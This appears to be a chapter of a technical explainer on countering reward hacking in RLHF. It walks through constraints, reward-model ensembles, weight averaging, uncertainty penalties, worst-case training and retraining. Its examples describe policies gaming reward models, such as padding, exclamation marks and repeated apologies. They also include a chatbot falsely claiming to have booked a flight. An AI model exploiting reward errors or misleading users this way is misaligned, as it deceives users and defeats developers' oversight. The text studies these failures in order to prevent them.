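Developers can address a broad bias directly if they can measure it. A *hard constraint* requires a second measure to stay above or below a limit, while the policy maximises the proxy reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[g]\geq b.$$

A common algorithm adds $g$ to the reward with a weight that rises when $g$ is below the limit $b$ and falls when it is above. With a fixed weighted sum, the policy can give up any amount of one objective if it gains enough of the other. Meta's chatbot became less helpful in this way as it gained hearts. A constraint could have held its helpfulness score at the baseline's 1.53, but Meta would have had to accept a smaller increase in hearts.

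In the padding example, a KL penalty with $\tau=0.25$ and capped scores produces 78% padded answers and 21% good ones. If a constraint keeps padded answers at 10%, the same penalty produces 85% good ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. The helpfulness score in Meta's system came from another reward model, which a policy could also learn to exploit. A constraint on an average allows very bad answers to a few prompts if the answers to other prompts make up for them. And a limit on padding does not correct a bias that developers have not noticed, such as a preference for flattery.

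## Making the decoder harder to exploit

Constraining the policy leaves the decoder's errors in place, so the policy can exploit them again once developers relax the constraint. Developers can instead correct the decoder, or discount its scores where it is likely to be wrong. Both approaches require information beyond a single score, and the source of that information determines which errors developers can remove.

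### Several reward models instead of one

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately for the same job, with different random starting points or different samples of the comparisons. Every model scores each answer, and the scores are combined into one proxy reward, usually by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The table shows the result of each rule for three reward models, with a multiple of 1.

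| Answer | True reward | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 2 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 exclamation marks | 0.5 | 5.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Padded answer | 1 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Unusual, excellent answer | 3 | 3.5, 3.2, 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Only one model overrates the answer with exclamation marks. The minimum and the spread penalty both rank that answer below the good one, but the mean does not, because one large error is enough to raise the average. None of the rules filters out the padded answer. All three models overrate it by about 2 points, and their scores are so close that there is hardly any spread to penalise. The minimum and the spread penalty can also be too cautious. In the last row, both rank an excellent answer below the ordinary one because one model underrates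 it.

Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, so developers must put the scores on a common scale before taking their minimum or spread. If one model's scores were all 10 points higher than the others', the minimum would never come from that model. Subtracting each model's score for the same reference answer from its other scores removes the constant.

An ensemble helps less when its members make the same errors. If each of four models independently has a 1% chance of overrating a bad answer, all four will overrate about one bad answer in 100 million. But if each of the other three independently has a 50% chance of overrating an answer that the first overrates, all four will overrate about one bad answer in 800, or about a dozen in 10,000.

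Coste and colleagues (2023) compared the mean, the worst case and an uncertainty-weighted score as ways to combine several reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Afrin and Shihab recount that ensembles held up better under optimisation when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, though some shared failures remained. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error, which they attributed partly to the members all starting from the same language model.

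Newer results give little reason to rely on an ensemble alone. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained a chatbot on a proxy reward from a 70-million-parameter model and measured its true reward with an 8-billion-parameter one. An ensemble raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, while the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.51. The ensemble produced the highest proxy reward of all the methods but the smallest gain in true reward. The study tested one ensemble design, and the researchers were proposing a rival method, but the result fits the earlier evidence that extra reward models may add little.

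### Averaging weights and predicting uncertainty

*Weight averaging* merges the models instead of their scores. Ramé and colleagues introduced it for reward models in *WARM* (2024). Developers average the corresponding internal parameters of several reward models and use the result as a single model. If each score is a weighted sum of the same features, this is identical to averaging the scores:

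$$\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\eta_j\Big)\cdot\phi(x,y)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\eta_j\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

For whole neural networks the equality is approximate, and it usually requires the models to start from the same pretrained network. Scoring with the merged model takes no more compute than scoring with a single model. Liu, Sun and Zheng report that merging smooths out errors peculiar to individual models and that it reduced reward hacking on held-out tests. But a merged model gives only one score, so there is no spread between models' scores to penalise. Ensembles also share the most errors when their members start from the same pretrained network, as merging usually requires.

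Developers can also estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists several ways, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes, and asking a language model how confident it is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over scores. One of its two justifications allows for the predicted distribution being wrong, and scores each answer by the worst distribution nearby. If $\lambda$ is the price per nat of moving away from the predicted distribution, the standard formula for that worst case is

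$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big],$$

which equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$ for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With $\lambda=1$, an answer with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 scores 1, while an answer with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.2 scores 1.9.

This kind of penalty lowers the scores of answers for which the training data are sparse or contradictory. But if annotators consistently preferred padded answers, a well-fitted model would predict high scores for them with little variance, so the penalty would barely reduce those scores.

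### Training for the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues base their chi-squared penalty on the assumption that the proxy reward has a correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng keep that assumption but train the policy to do well under the least favourable true reward that satisfies it.

Rescale the proxy reward $\tilde R$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The set $\mathcal R$ of possible true rewards contains every function $R$ with

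$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(R)=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\,\tilde R]=\rho,$$

and the training problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

Fixing the mean and the standard deviation does not change which policy is best. Nobody has to search through the set, because the minimum has a formula. Every $R$ in it can be written as

$$R=\rho\tilde R+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W,$$

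where $W$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $\tilde R$. Only $W$ is unknown. It does most harm when it is negative wherever the policy acts more often than the reference policy did, but it has to stay uncorrelated with the proxy reward. Its lowest possible average is therefore $-\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' state-action frequencies. The training problem becomes

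$$\max_\pi\ \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}.$$

The last square root measures the change in behaviour that the gain in proxy reward does not account for. In the earlier example, $\rho=0.8$ and the policy gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward. At $\chi^2=4$, that gain accounts for the whole change, so the policy is certain to gain 1.6 standard deviations of true reward, where the earlier bound guaranteed only 1. At $\chi^2=25$, the new bound is −1.15 and the old one −1.25, so neither guarantees an improvement.

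The assumption places no limit on rewards for behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The worst case for such behaviour is therefore arbitrarily bad, and the policy has to avoid it altogether. To estimate the divergence, Liu, Sun and Zheng trained the same kind of second network as Laidlaw and colleagues, but more thoroughly. They suspect the network still misses rare behaviour.

They compared the two methods on the same five tasks. The worst-case columns give the lowest possible change in true reward, in standard deviations, leaving out behaviour that the second network marked as new. Insulin rewards are in thousands.

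| Task | True reward, reference | True reward, chi-squared | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, chi-squared | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Grid game | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
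| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training improved on the reference policy in every task, though the chi-squared penalty reached a higher true reward in three of them. The worst cases also improved in every task, by a very large amount in two. But they are all still negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained policy is better than the reference policy in any of the tasks.

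The method's performance also depends on $\rho$. In the grid game, the true reward was 8.24 at $\rho=0.4$ but 0.13 at $\rho=0.1$ and 0.16 at $\rho=0.7$, both far below the reference policy's 5.96. The researchers picked $\rho$ by the worst-case score, which developers can calculate without knowing the true reward. They suggest starting with a moderate value.

A second version narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. It achieved a true reward of −675 in the traffic task and −9.9 in the pandemic task, both better than the general version. Designers can also use the worst-case weights to see which feature the policy could be exploiting. With the proxy's own features, the guaranteed changes were positive, at 0.20 and 0.65. But in both tasks the true reward included a feature that the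 proxy lacked, and with the correct features the guaranteed changes fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

### Retraining on the policy's newest behaviour

All these methods use the labels developers already have, while retraining adds new ones. Developers sample answers from the current policy, ask people to compare them, refit the reward model and continue training the policy.

New labels are especially informative about an error that the policy is exploiting. Suppose again that a reward model adds 0.05 points per exclamation mark, although people don't care about the marks. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about that weight grows with the square of the difference in marks. Comparing an answer that has 100 marks with one that has none therefore gives as much information as 10,000 comparisons between answers that differ by one mark. If nothing else about the answers is uncertain,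 100 such comparisons are enough to estimate the weight to within about 0.002 points. The typical error on an answer with 100 marks then falls from 5 points to 0.2.

This only works if the compared answers differ in the exploited feature. Once the policy puts 100 marks in every answer, comparing its answers provides no information about the marks. This may partly explain why the starting point mattered in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Developers can avoid the problem by also comparing new answers with the reference policy's. They need to keep the old comparisons too, or the new reward model may repeat mistakes that the old labels had ruled out.

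Retraining the decoder on new labels fails when people make the same mistake as the decoder, and can make the error larger. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims to have booked a flight, and the decoder predicts that 60% of people will prefer this to an honest admission of failure. If 80% of people prefer it because they believe it, retraining raises the false claim's scoring lead from 0.41 points to 1.39. The decoder now predicts people's preferences correctly, but the chatbot still misleads them, and only better-informed judges could correct that.

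### Updating the reward model from the policy's internal states

Collecting new judgements at every step would be slow, so some researchers have looked for signals that are available during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, begin with a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

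Their method gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the activations in the policy's last layer as it processes an answer. Huang and colleagues found that these states differ between normal and exploitative answers. The average similarity was 0.75 among normal answers and 0.67 among exploitative ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

At each training step on conversations, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt. A small added module combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's own representation of each answer, and the reward model scores the result. After the policy update, the method trains the module and the final scoring layer on a new preference pair made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Scores tend to become nearly equal late in training, so the objective includes an extra term that widens the gaps between them. The rest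 of the reward model stays fixed, so the method adds little computation.

The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained Llama 3 8B model's answers to a fixed set of answers, adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer updated, without hidden states | 31.0% |
| Hidden states replaced with random noise | 25.4% |
| Full method | 34.5% |

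The updated reward model also matched recorded preferences more often than the fixed one (78.6% compared with 72.3%). Replacing the hidden states with random noise made the policy worse, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information about quality.

However, nobody tested whether the method would have stopped the apologies. The new preference pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if it ranks an apology highest, the update trains it to prefer apologies more strongly. The hidden states could help it distinguish apologetic answers from others, but they would not help it learn which kind people prefer. The paper proves that the upper bound on the reward model's error is lower when the model uses well-aligned hidden states, but the error itself may not be lower.

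Huang and colleagues also describe an approach that targets the fault in this example more closely. It adds training data designed to separate an answer's relevance to the prompt from features unrelated to the prompt. An apology that earns reward whatever the question would be such a feature.

### Feedback about a situation from outside it

Everitt and colleagues asked when a learner can remove systematic errors completely. In their basic model, the learner reads a situation's reward only while in that situation, so the house robot has no other reading to contradict the false one it gets in the shower.

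They then let the learner receive information about situations other than its current one, which they call *decoupled* feedback. A supervisor might occasionally evaluate a recording, or the robot might watch an expert choose where to go. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that sensors fail in at most one room. The robot reads 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen, and 1 for the shower while in the shower. Either reading could be false, so three possibilities remain: both rooms are worthless, both are good, or only the shower is good. If the robot can also assess the shower from the kitchen and the hallway, and both readings are 0, the reading in the shower must be false.

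The general theorem assumes that at most $q$ situations distort the readings made there. The learner can then find the true reward of every situation if it can observe each one from a situation known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different situations. Of $2q+1$ readings from different situations, at most $q$ are false, so the majority is right. The learner's average regret per step falls to zero in the long run. The proof relies on random exploration, and its upper limit on the time needed is very large. For 10 situations and 4 actions, with any situation reachable in about 3 steps, the limit is 49 million steps.

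This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the assumption rules out errors that are consistent from every viewpoint. The assumption suits faults that depend on where the sensor is, such as a short circuit. Everitt and colleagues note that dealing with systematic human irrationality probably requires other assumptions. For example, if everyone likes flattery, a majority vote will favour it from any viewpoint.

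For a decoder of human signals, the equivalent is a judgement from someone the policy has not influenced, such as a person who checks the airline's records, rather than from the user who believes the false booking is real.

### Repairing decoders of bodily signals

Brain decoders have much more random noise than reward models for text, so repeated readings help them more. In the earlier example of the drifting robot arm, a majority vote over three independent readings would raise the share of collisions read as errors from 95% to 99.3%. The share of slow drifts read as errors would fall from 5% to 0.7%, and the share of correct movements from 10% to 2.8%.

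The vote nearly eliminates the decoder's errors on collisions and correct movements, but it also makes the decoder accept the drift more consistently. With the reward set to 0.5 minus the rate of detected errors, the average reward is still higher for the drift (0.493) than for a correct movement (0.472), and the policy now learns from a less noisy reward.

Showing one person the same movement again reduces sensor noise, but the movement is less surprising the second time, and the person may get bored. Participants in the 2025 near-infrared study by Santaniello and colleagues already described some of the simulations as boring to watch. Additional viewers can catch mistakes that one person misses, as Xu and colleagues' pooled recordings suggest, but not mistakes that almost everyone overlooks.

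*Recalibration* to a new person addresses a systematic error, the mismatch between that person's brain signals and those in the training data. In the near-infrared study, recalibrating with about a fifth of a new person's recordings barely lifted the two-class score above chance, but raised the three-class score from chance level or below to between 35% and 51%. Each task lasted two to five minutes, so a fifth of the data was at most a minute of recording per task.

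Decoders trained on only one person did much better on that person's held-out data, with F1 scores of 79% for two classes and 75% for three, but none of them worked on anyone else. Those scores may be too high, because the decoder read overlapping stretches of signal. Unless the team kept neighbouring stretches on the same side of the split between training and test data, some test data would be nearly identical to training data. Developers would also need to recalibrate each decoder as the person's attention and workload change.

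Recalibration can correct a decoder that misreads one person's waveform, but it doesn't help when a viewer never noticed the drift, because there is no error response to detect.

Combining sensors can reduce both kinds of error, depending on where the errors arise. If two sensors have equally large errors with correlation $c$, averaging their readings multiplies the error variance by $(1+c)/2$. The variance halves when the errors are independent, but falls by only a tenth when $c=0.8$. Combining EEG with near-infrared recordings could therefore reduce errors specific to one technique. Santaniello and colleagues suggest adding EEG, muscle activity and skin conductance to their near-infrared recordings, but have not tested the combination.

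All of those sensors measure the same viewer. When the viewer misses a mistake, the sensors' errors coincide, and $c$ is close to 1 in the cases where the policy could benefit. A position sensor on the arm would detect the drift whether or not the viewer noticed it.
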